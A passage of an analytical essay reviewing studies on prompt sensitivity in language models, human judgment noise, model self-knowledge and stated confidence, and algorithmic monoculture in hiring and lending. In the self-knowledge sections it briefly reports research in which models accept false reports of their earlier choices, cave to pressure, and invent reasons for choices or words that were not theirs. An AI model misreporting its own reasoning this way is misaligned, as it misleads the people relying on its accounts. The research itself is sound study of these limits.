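Researchers can also predict, to some extent, which models will be more sensitive. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that sensitivity was lower in models that were fine-tuned, larger or dense, meaning that every part of the network works on every token. It was also lower when the prompt included solved examples. *LANTERN* found no clear relation between size and robustness to typing errors, but the two results may not conflict because they use different measures. Qin and colleagues split a model's output score into contributions from combinations of input words and tracked how those contributions changed, so a model could become steadier by their measure without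 giving fewer wrong answers.

### Whether one wording will work

Predicting a single case is harder, and two studies tried it. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, took 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA and had language models write nine variations of each. Two small open models then answered each original question and its variations. The predictor's task was to determine from one version whether the model would answer it correctly.

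The team tried several kinds of methods. Some involved asking a language model whether it could answer the question. Others were text classifiers trained on 70% of the questions and tested on the rest. A third group came from search engine research, where they are used to estimate how well a query will work.

On TriviaQA, the best methods correctly predicted whether a prompt would work about 66% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that the models answered 45% to 48% of the prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right 52% to 55% of the time. On HotpotQA, the models answered only about 11% of the prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right 89% of the time, compared with 71% for the best method. But accuracy understates how useful that method is, because always predicting failure never finds a prompt that works. About 22% of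 the prompts the method marked as answerable were answered correctly, twice the overall rate.

However, these scores are weak evidence about sensitivity to wording. A predictor can reach 66% by telling easy questions from hard ones, without knowing how wording affects the answers. The models usually did well on the variations of a question when they had answered the original correctly, and badly when they hadn't, so difficulty alone would be a useful guide. Some variations also changed the meaning of the question. "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" became "At which geographical location do the Blue and White Niles meet", and the model's answer, "Sudan's confluence", counted as wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum. A person might well have answered the second version differently too.

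Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, controlled the changes more strictly. They wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differed in one detail. In most families the detail was irrelevant, and software checked that it did not appear in the formula for the answer. In the few others, the versions gave the same quantity in different units.

One problem is to find the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second. Its text also includes the laboratory's floor area, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres depending on the version. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules in all four versions, but the probability it gave to that answer was 2.8 times lower in the last version than in the first. The team called a family of versions sensitive if the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 between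 the first version and any of the others, so a family could be sensitive even if the model's answer never changed.

By this definition, Qwen was sensitive on 70 of the 140 families in the main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B on 32, and both on 25. If the two models' sensitivities were unrelated, they would share about 16 families (70 × 32 / 140), so an overlap of 25 is well beyond chance. Qwen was sensitive on 78% of the families where Llama was, compared with 50% of all families. Llama was sensitive on 36% of the families where Qwen was, compared with 23% of all families. One model's sensitivity therefore helps predict another's to a limited extent, and the team's conclusion that sensitivity belongs to a pairing of model and problem is only partly right.

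An irrelevant number's closeness to the answer helps predict its effect only in extreme cases. Some of the largest drops in the probability of the right answer occurred when the two numbers were almost equal. For a problem with an answer of 6.928 newton-metres, Qwen's probability for the right answer fell by a factor of more than 20,000 when the problem mentioned an unrelated torque of 6.9, although Qwen got all four versions wrong anyway. Across 100 families with irrelevant numbers in the same units as the answer, the correlation between closeness and the size of the drop was only 0.07. Nobody has yet given these problems to people, who might also be distracted by a number so close to the right one.

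### Clues from human disagreement

An experienced claims manager knows which files the staff will disagree about, such as those with vague policy wording or incomplete evidence. If a model also gives inconsistent answers on those files, the manager's experience is somewhat useful for predicting where the model will be inconsistent.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides the best evidence that it is. The study took 100 texts from each of 14 political science papers. Three doctoral students decided whether each text belonged to a category, such as negative campaigning. Seven open models made the same decisions under 64 prompts, which came from including or leaving out each of six components, such as the definition of the category or the classification rules. If a share $p$ of the prompts led a model to answer yes, its disagreement on that text was

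$$2p(1-p)$$

This is the probability that two prompts, drawn at random with replacement, lead to different answers. In the seven papers on which the students were more consistent, the average for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was 4.1% on texts where the students agreed and 16.5% on texts where they did not. For six of the seven models, the probability was roughly two to four times as high on the disputed texts, both in these papers and in those on which the students were less consistent. Mistral 7B, the oldest model, showed no significant difference.

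However, only 19% of the texts in those seven papers were disputed. Weighting GPT-OSS's averages by the number of texts shows that about half of its total disagreement between prompts fell on texts that the students had not disputed. A claims manager who sent only the contentious files for extra checks would miss about half of the model's inconsistencies.

The prompts in this study also differed in content as well as form. Removing the classification rules takes away information, which naturally matters most in borderline cases. The study shows that people can predict where a change in instructions will matter, which is not quite the same as predicting where an extra space will matter.

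Repeated answers from the same model were a less dependable clue. When seven models labelled each text ten times with an unchanged prompt, three changed their answers significantly more often on disputed texts. GPT-OSS changed its answer at least once on 41% of disputed texts, compared with 11% of the rest. The other four models showed no clear difference.

### Clues from the model's internal state

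Someone with access to a model's weights can look for signs of sensitivity before the model answers. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt as input, to predict which families were sensitive for Qwen. They compared it with signals that are easier to obtain, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sensitive family ranks above a randomly chosen stable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

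| Signal | What the predictor needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for whether the answer will be right | Internal numbers | 0.77 |
| Probe for sensitivity | Internal numbers | 0.76 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | Output probabilities | 0.73 |
| Difference between answers to two versions | Two queries | 0.67 |
| Words of the prompt | The prompt | 0.65 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Several runs | 0.54 |
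| Another model's opinion | A second model | 0.48 |

The internal numbers help predict sensitivity, but they add little beyond the output probabilities. The gap between 0.76 and 0.73 is well within the margin of error for 135 families. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 10% of stable families, the sensitivity probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and the uncertainty signal missed 64%. The probe for correctness did as well as the probe for sensitivity, so both are probably detecting, in part, that the problem is hard for the model.

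It is also unclear how far the probe works beyond the problems it was trained on. Most test families resembled one in the training set. When the team held out a whole branch of physics, the score was 0.75, which they could not distinguish from training on shuffled labels. An insurer would face a further obstacle, because creating the training labels requires knowing the right answer to each problem.

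Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approached the question mathematically. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the internal numbers for two prompts with the same meaning, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability of the right answer $y$. For small differences,

$$|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

The first factor on the right measures how steeply the answer's log-probability changes as the internal numbers change, and the second is the distance between the two prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, this distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones, whereas image classifiers tend to draw inputs of the same class together. When the researchers forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive, which is evidence that the distance is one cause of the sensitivity.

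The product is only an upper limit on the change. If the steepness were 0.02 and the distance 70, the limit would be 1.4, so the answer's probability could change by a factor of up to about four. It could also stay the same, if the two prompts differ in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. The formula is also reliable only for small differences, and 70 may not be small. Even so, Liu and Chu found that the limit correlates strongly with PromptSensiScore, so it may help rank prompts by risk.

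### Finding failures that a short test missed

Results on one prompt can also help predict results on similar prompts. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small open models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark and counted unsafe responses. They ran every prompt five times, and then 150 times in a separate test. Each prompt's wording stayed the same across runs, so the study concerns sampling noise, not the effect of rewording.

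Qwen 2.5 7B's overall rate of unsafe responses was 7.50% with five runs per prompt and 7.54% with 150, so five runs were enough to predict the average. They were much worse at showing which prompts could fail. The number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 with five runs to 1,554 with 150. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of passing all five runs, but a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150.

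The researchers then trained a classifier on the short test to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma 3n, compared with 10% expected by chance. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did almost as well for Qwen. Most prompts in Qwen's top tenth did not fail even in the long test.

### What an insurer can predict now

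An insurer that buys answers over the internet usually sees only text. It can still estimate how many decisions a new form would change by running a sample of old claims through both the current form and the proposed one. If the decision changes on 10 of 500 claims, the insurer can expect about 200 changed decisions in the next 10,000 similar claims, with a plausible range of roughly 110 to 360. It cannot tell which claimants will be affected, though its staff can make a partial guess because decisions on contentious claims are more likely to change.

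The insurer can test whether a planned change will affect a claim already on file by running the claim through the model with and without the change and comparing the results. With greedy decoding and fixed arithmetic, one run of each version gives an exact answer. Otherwise, each version needs several runs. The insurer can't do this test properly with a human assessor, who will remember the first valuation when making the second. In this respect, a model's single answers are more predictable than a person's. But the test covers only changes that somebody has thought to try, so it would miss a stray space that nobody noticed.

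Someone with access to a model's output probabilities or internal numbers can also rank claims by risk before making any comparison. The published evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and even in those models the rankings miss most of the sensitive cases when false alarms are kept to a tolerable rate. Developers have this access to their strongest models, but none of these studies shows that anyone can reliably predict how a new change will affect a single answer without testing that change.

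The gap in predictability between people and models is therefore smaller than Schneier and Sanders suggest. Experience with people is a fair guide to which cases will be unstable for both, but finding out which changes of form will affect a model requires testing that model. The test results also go out of date faster than knowledge about people. Survey designers can still use findings on question order from decades ago, whereas the effect of typing errors can change greatly from one Qwen model to the next. An insurer that has identified the weak points of its current model may have to start again when the provider retires that model.

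## Whether people and models know that they are inconsistent

Outsiders can learn about a judge's inconsistency only through tests and records. A judge who noticed it unaided would save them much of that work. Schneier and Sanders imply that people come closer to noticing it than models do, since they describe models as equally confident whether right or wrong.

Knowing that one is inconsistent can mean several things. Suppose an assessor values a claim at 12,000 dollars in March, then at 9,000 in June when the same file comes back on a redesigned form. The assessor might remember the March figure, or might have been suitably unsure of it at the time. The assessor might also have been able to predict in March that a new form would lower the figure, or to identify the form in June as the reason for the drop. Memory, calibrated confidence, forecasting and explanation are separate abilities,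 so an assessor who remembers the March figure may still not know why it changed.

### What the insurance audit found

The best-known evidence about people comes from an insurance company described in *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. The company's executives wrote five representative cases for underwriters, who set premiums, and five for claims adjusters, who estimate the final cost of a claim. Each employee valued two or three cases, working alone and unaware that the study was about disagreement.

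Most executives expected two employees' figures to differ by 10% of their average or less. Another 828 senior executives from many industries gave a median guess of 10%. The actual median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. If one underwriter quotes $9,500, a second quote would be $10,500 at a 10% difference and $16,700 at a 55% difference.

In a *Harvard Business Review* article, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) report noise audits at two financial firms. Executives expected employees' judgments to differ by 5% to 10%, but they differed by an average of 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Experience did not help, as the figures for staff with at least five years' experience were 46% and 62%. According to the article, experience makes professionals more confident, and because they also respect their colleagues, they assume those colleagues would agree with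 them.

The audits mainly show how little people know about one another's judgments. An underwriter who never sees a colleague's quote for the same risk can't notice that their quotes differ. Some organisations prefer to keep such disagreements out of sight. *Noise* describes a school admissions office where second readers used to rate applications without seeing the first reader's rating. The readers disagreed so often that the school started showing second readers the first rating.

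### What people remember of their own judgments

People also disagree with themselves. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues note that software developers who estimated the time for the same task on two separate days gave figures that differed by 71% on average. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) mentions that fingerprint examiners sometimes change their opinion when they see the same prints again weeks later. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Kahneman says that people give different answers to a repeated problem when they don't recognise it as the same one.

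Even people who remember the question can be wrong about their earlier answer. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views, and their attitudes moved towards the position they had argued. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, participants reported their new attitude as their old one. A control group recalled its earlier opinions accurately, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the error.

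People can fail to notice that their choice has been switched seconds after they made it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

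When the face they had chosen was swapped for another, participants noticed at once in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Even counting every later sign of detection, they noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to detect than swaps between similar ones. People justified the choice they had not made with as much detail and certainty as their real choices, and some cited features found only on the new face. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

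Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with a task closer to professional judgment. Fifty online workers chose the better of two AI-written responses and then justified their choice. On four trials each, the page showed them the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One worker picked an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then saw a response that called Lucifer a planet, and praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

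People who don't object to a swap may still know about it, however. About 40% of Wu's participants showed some awareness of the swaps, although even those who later described the trick had let most swaps pass. *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* found that when people missed a swap of their investment or pension choices, 62% of their responses still followed their original preferences, so some trace of the first choice evidently survives. Choice blindness is only indirect evidence about noise, because the experimenter changes the outcome and the participant's judgment may have stayed the same. Bem and McConnell's experiment is closer to the case of the assessor in June, since the participants' attitudes had changed.

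### What people say influenced them

Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments tested whether people can name an irrelevant influence on their judgments. In one, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

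In another experiment, researchers came close to asking people how a change of wording would affect their answers. Seventy-five students predicted how much electric shock they would accept in a study. Some had read a sentence promising "no permanent damage". The sentence did not affect their predictions, but most who read it thought it had. Students who had not read it tended to think, also wrongly, that it would have made them more willing.

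People are sometimes right about their reasons, and a third experiment suggests why. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five features, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then rated her and reported how each feature had influenced their ratings. The reported influences correlated with the actual influences at 0.94 for ratings of her intelligence, but at −0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her. A separate group, who saw only a short description of each feature, guessed the influences on both ratings about as accurately as the participants had reported them.

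Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgments with general theories about what influences judgments. These theories are accurate for judgments of intelligence but inaccurate for judgments of liking. Nisbett and Wilson also propose a strict standard for self-knowledge that requires people's reports about themselves to be more accurate than observers' guesses.

They also list weaknesses in their evidence. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and the researchers had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data found signs that people had some access to their reasons. The experiments therefore support the claim that people often miss an irrelevant influence, but not that they always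 do.

### Memory between separate calls

Answering a request does not change a language model's weights, so the model keeps nothing between separate requests. If an insurer sends a claim in March and again in June, the model cannot compare its two figures unless software adds the March figure to the June prompt.

When the earlier answer is in the prompt, many models notice a false report of it. Wu had 15 models choose between two responses, left each model's answer in the conversation, and then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted the false report in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. Wu also swapped the responses that human participants had chosen, and they let 91% of the swaps pass. The comparison favors the models because their own answers were still in the conversation, while the people saw only the swapped response.

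Wu then reduced the model's first answer to a bare label, with no reasoning. Four models accepted false reports significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1's rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still detected nearly all of them. Wu takes this as evidence that detection depends on matching text and not on genuine self-monitoring. That fits the four models, but the other six could still detect false reports with only the label. In another condition, the experimenter reported the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. The median model did so 91.4% of the time.

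Showing a model its earlier answer also makes the new one less independent. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model that can see its earlier answer is biased towards keeping it. When the researchers told the model the answer came from a different model, the bias shrank greatly. An insurer that put the March valuation into the June prompt would probably get more consistent figures, for much the same reason that the admissions office got fewer disagreements once second readers could see the first rating.

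### Stated confidence

A model without memory could still signal that an answer is fragile by stating low confidence in it. This puts a simple limit on confidence. Suppose a model accepts a claim on one form and rejects it on another, with confidence $c_1$ in the first decision and $c_2$ in the second. Only one of the two can be right, so the confidences are coherent only if

$$c_1 + c_2 \le 1$$

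If a model gives opposite answers to two forms of the same yes-or-no question, with a stated confidence of 80% each time, its accuracy over the two forms is only 50%, because exactly one answer is right. The same is true of two human assessors who are each 80% sure of opposite decisions.

A model's stated confidence can nevertheless help show which of its answers are right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and had them state a confidence with each answer. After one disputed question was dropped, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so these figures are imprecise, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that models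 are as confident when wrong as when right.

Checking the answer key showed that, of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors, four were correct answers and one was on the disputed question. For example, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model correctly answered eight. The check mattered because a correct answer that the key marks as wrong looks just like an overconfident mistake.

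A model's stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence in three equivalent ways, one of which was to ask for the probability that the answer was wrong. The two rewordings changed the confidence by an average of 0.04 to 0.08 from the original wording and moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. An insurer that automatically paid claims above that threshold would pay some of them because of how it worded the question.

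High AUROC also does not mean that a model can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer et al., 2026) shows this with a simulation. Each question has a difficulty, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each answer to it is right with a probability of one minus the difficulty. An estimator reports that probability as its confidence, whatever the answer. Its confidence matches the answers' accuracy almost perfectly and its AUROC is 0.83, yet it gives two contradictory answers to the same question the same score.

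Real methods have a similar weakness. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o. Most methods correctly gave steady scores when the prompt changed but the meaning of the answer did not. However, they were poor at giving different scores to answers that differed in meaning. So a model that values a claim at 12,000 on one form and at 9,000 on another may well report similar confidence in both.

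*Geometric Parrots* (2026) recorded models' answers to questions about images, and their stated confidence, before and after a second message. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Luna gave up its answer at an adjusted rate of 61 percentage points, but its mean confidence rose by 0.033. Across 30 combinations of model and condition, mean confidence never moved by more than 0.079. A second message is a much stronger intervention than a stray space, and a mean can hide rises and falls that cancel. Still, someone who saw only the mean confidence would not have guessed that so many answers had changed.

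*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports extreme overconfidence, with models' stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy across several wordings of the prompt. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, accuracy must have been 40% or less. That is low for a set of tests that includes sorting sentences into positive and negative, so part of the gap may come from misreading the models' answers. Models sometimes decline to answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that they had near-zero confidence on questions they left unanswered but high confidence in their wrong answers.

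### Agreement between repeated answers

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If a model gives a certain answer to a prompt with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the probability that $k$ further runs all give that answer is

$$P(\text{all agree}) = p^k$$

If a model gives an answer with a probability of 0.95, three further runs will all repeat it 86% of the time, compared with 22% for an answer with a probability of 0.6. These rates are the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so disagreement between runs measures only sampling noise and cannot reveal an error that every run shares.

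Meyer and colleagues tested this signal with three further answers to each question. Its AUROC was 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, well below that of stated confidence. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three further answers agreed with the wrong answer. With so few errors, the true share for DeepSeek could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%, but even 20% would be a problem for an insurer that treated unanimity as proof. Averaging agreement with stated confidence did not reliably improve results for either model.

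For the same reason, agreement predicts prompt sensitivity poorly. On Mishra and colleagues' physics problems, it did barely better than guessing.

### Self-prediction and explanation

To predict its answer to a reworded question, a model must have some information about how it would respond to a prompt it has not yet seen. Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues tested a simpler form of self-prediction in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and a second model to predict the first model's answers from records of its behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard of beating an observer. The team found this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

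Forecasting the effect of a blank line is harder, because the model has to predict its answers with and without the line accurately enough to detect the difference. Suppose the line changes 5% of answers and the model predicts each version correctly 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, at least one of its two predictions is wrong in 19% of cases. Most of the changes it forecasts would then be prediction errors. A model may therefore predict its own answers well in general and still be of little use for forecasting which ones a blank line will change.

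The evidence on whether models can detect what is influencing them is also limited. In a 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's computation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The best models detected it only about 20% of the time, which Wu cites as a sign of weak self-monitoring. Some detection is therefore possible, but noticing an inserted concept is a different task from working out that a separator changed a valuation.

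Models also produce plausible explanations for things they did not do. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) secretly replaced the word "the" in a model's answer while the model was still writing it. In two trials, the models flagged the replacement as an error but gave a false cause. Qwen2.5-72B called the word "rowboat" its own mistake and wrote that it had meant to say something else, and a smaller Qwen model attributed the odd word in its answer to a typing error by the user. Wu describes a case in which DeepSeek-V3 accepted a choice it had not made and defended it with reasons that contradicted its earlier ones, much as people did with the swapped photographs.

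### Which ability separates people from models

Memory is the clearest difference. An assessor may forget a claim or misremember an earlier opinion, but might still recognise the file in June. A model that receives the two versions in separate requests cannot connect them unless software supplies the first answer. The assessor can also learn from an audit that the new form lowers valuations and be more careful with the next claim, whereas the model must be given that warning in every prompt or be retrained.

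This difference depends on how an organisation sets up its software. A database can keep every prompt and answer word for word, which no assessor could do. A program can compare the March and June valuations without showing either to the model.

On the other three abilities, the evidence does not show that people do better. Professionals become more confident with experience without agreeing more, and the stated confidence of some models separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. People wrongly predicted the effect of a reassuring sentence, and shoppers denied an influence that was plain from the pattern of their choices. None of these studies compared how well people and models predict or explain changes in answers to the same reworded questions, so either could still be better by some degree.

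People can also fail to notice their own inconsistency, so the claim that this makes machine inconsistency special is mostly wrong. The insurer's staff did not notice theirs until an audit revealed differences that one executive estimated cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year in underwriting alone.

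## What happens when many institutions use one model

Suppose ten banks each reject 20% of loan applicants, and one person applies to all ten. If the banks decide independently, the chance that all of them reject her is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$$

or about one in ten million. If all ten banks send her application to one deterministic model with the same prompt, they all get the same answer, and the chance is one in five.

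Each bank rejects as many people as before, and the average applicant still gets two rejections out of ten. But among a million applicants, independent banks would probably not reject anybody ten times, while banks sharing one model would reject 200,000 people ten times each and nobody else even once.

When many institutions use one model, they create an extreme case of monoculture, which means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that share components. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field if they all grow the same crop.

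Human loan officers fall somewhere between the two figures, mainly because they look at the same facts. Suppose one applicant in ten has weak finances, and each officer rejects these applicants 80% of the time and everyone else about 13% of the time. Each bank still rejects 20% of applicants. Even if the officers decide independently about each person, about one applicant in 93 gets ten rejections, roughly 100,000 times as many as before. Nearly all of these applicants have weak finances, so most of this agreement is not error.

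Shared prejudice also makes people agree. But *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) points out that prejudice varies between employers, citing a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Employers also have different needs, and two managers with the same prejudice may still pick different members of the group they are biased against.

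Language models don't quite reach the other extreme, because of sampling noise. Suppose a model rejects 15% of applicants in every run and another 10% in half of its runs. Each bank again rejects 20%. About 15% of applicants now get ten rejections, because almost everyone in the second group is accepted by at least one bank. If the banks used different prompts, a few more applicants would be accepted somewhere.

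### Four million job applications

The best evidence from real decisions concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of current employees in a role from those of random people, and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. These classifiers are not language models, and they always give the same score to the same game results.

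Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected half of its applicants, only one person in a thousand would have been rejected from all ten. The actual rejection rate was even lower, averaging about 42%.

Most of these people had not been scored by the same classifier ten times. Only 42 classifiers served more than one employer, and few applicants were scored by the same one at two companies. But one vendor had built all of them, largely on the same twelve games, and it reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Somebody who played badly after a poor night's sleep would therefore have carried that result into every application for most of a year. Reusing the results turned occasion noise, which would normally vary between interviews, into an error that many employers shared.

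To find out whether these applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the team had pymetrics run 939 people through 495 classifiers. Each person would have received at least 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

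For comparison, the team reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants whom every firm ignored was almost exactly what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. The team suggests that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised screening.

This comparison probably makes human employers look more independent than they are. The experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removes the main reason for employers to agree. This is like removing everyone with weak finances from the loan officer example. The experimenters also generally did not send the same résumé twice, so the reanalysis had to count two résumés as one applicant if they matched on characteristics such as name, race and club memberships. Some of the firms may also have used screening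 software.

The study also did not test whether the games predict success at work. The 4% measures shared rejections, which may not all be errors, since a good recruiter might also have turned some of those people down everywhere.

### Models that share only some parts

Companies often start from the same base model and adapt it to their own needs, so it matters how much sharing it takes to produce the same rejections. *Picking on the Same Person* measures this with a ratio:

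$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{share expected if the systems failed independently}}$$

If two systems each fail 20% of people, independence predicts that both will fail 4%. If both actually fail 8%, then $H$ is 2.

In the first experiments, the team trained simple models on credit and census records, giving them either the same records or separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally had a higher $H$, but their error rates were almost identical to those of the others, so checking only accuracy would have missed the difference. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so checking for bias against groups could miss it too.

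The results for shared base models were mixed. In one test, models judged whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings, and whether they were wearing necklaces. Models trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs had the highest $H$, although the researchers had expected it to be highest for models that shared CLIP, an image model that OpenAI had trained on a very large collection of pictures. The researchers guess that CLIP's broader training kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of one small collection.

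The method of adaptation also mattered. For both CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, training only a thin final layer on top of the unchanged base model gave a higher $H$ than retraining the whole network. But a third method, which left more than 99.9% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged, gave about the same $H$ as full retraining, so the number of shared weights does not explain the results.

These models are old and small, and each one in a group performed a different task, unlike ten banks judging the same loan. Still, the experiments are a reason not to assume that every company building on one base model will make the same mistakes. An insurer that only writes its own prompt for a hosted model changes none of the weights, so by analogy this is closer to training only a thin final layer than to retraining the whole model.

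### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Sharing a model can also harm the institutions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiters, whose rankings are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

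This example uses one of their ranking models, the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. Three candidates are worth 200,000 dollars, 100,000 dollars and nothing to the firm that hires them. The factor is 0.50 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm, so the recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives one firm's expected gain in thousands of dollars.

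| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both switch. Each ends up with 123.6 instead of the 124.1 it would have had if both had kept their recruiters.

Sharing an algorithm can hurt a firm that chooses second. If it uses the same algorithm as its rival, it has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it gets its own first choice unless the rival has already hired that person. A first choice is usually better than a second choice from an equally accurate ranking, so a small gain in accuracy from the shared algorithm may not make up for losing an independent ranking.

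Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the recruiters are, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm choosing second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

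The losses are small in most of the published examples. In one, the firms lose about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's gain falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in other cases it helps. A better algorithm also removes the problem. If the algorithm in the table put the best candidate first 64% of the time, each firm would gain 126.9 by sharing it, more than it would gain by using the recruiters. This loss from monoculture therefore fails the test of equal error rates, which is good news because the loss can disappear as models improve.

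### The case against systemic exclusion

Most critics are more concerned about the applicant. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argue that monoculture can wrong applicants even when no single decision does. Suppose one employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is silly, but in their view it does not wrong the people it turns away, because employers do not owe applicants an efficient search for talent. If every employer adopts the rule, however, the same people cannot get work at all, and a harm that large needs a justification, which the rule lacks.

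A sensible rule is partly justified because it serves the employer, but Creel and Hellman doubt that this is always enough. Their argument doesn't depend on discrimination against a group. A model could pass the usual tests of fairness and still turn away the same individuals everywhere, which they call systemic exclusion. They would rather make decisions less uniform, for instance by choosing at random among several almost equally good models, than try to remove every arbitrary rule.

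In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) judge how serious a case is by treating each decision as a bottleneck and asking how many people and opportunities it affects, and how strictly it controls access to those opportunities. A model is a severe bottleneck if ten banks use it to reject applicants outright, but a mild one if a single bank uses it as a tie-breaker.

### The reply from fixed places

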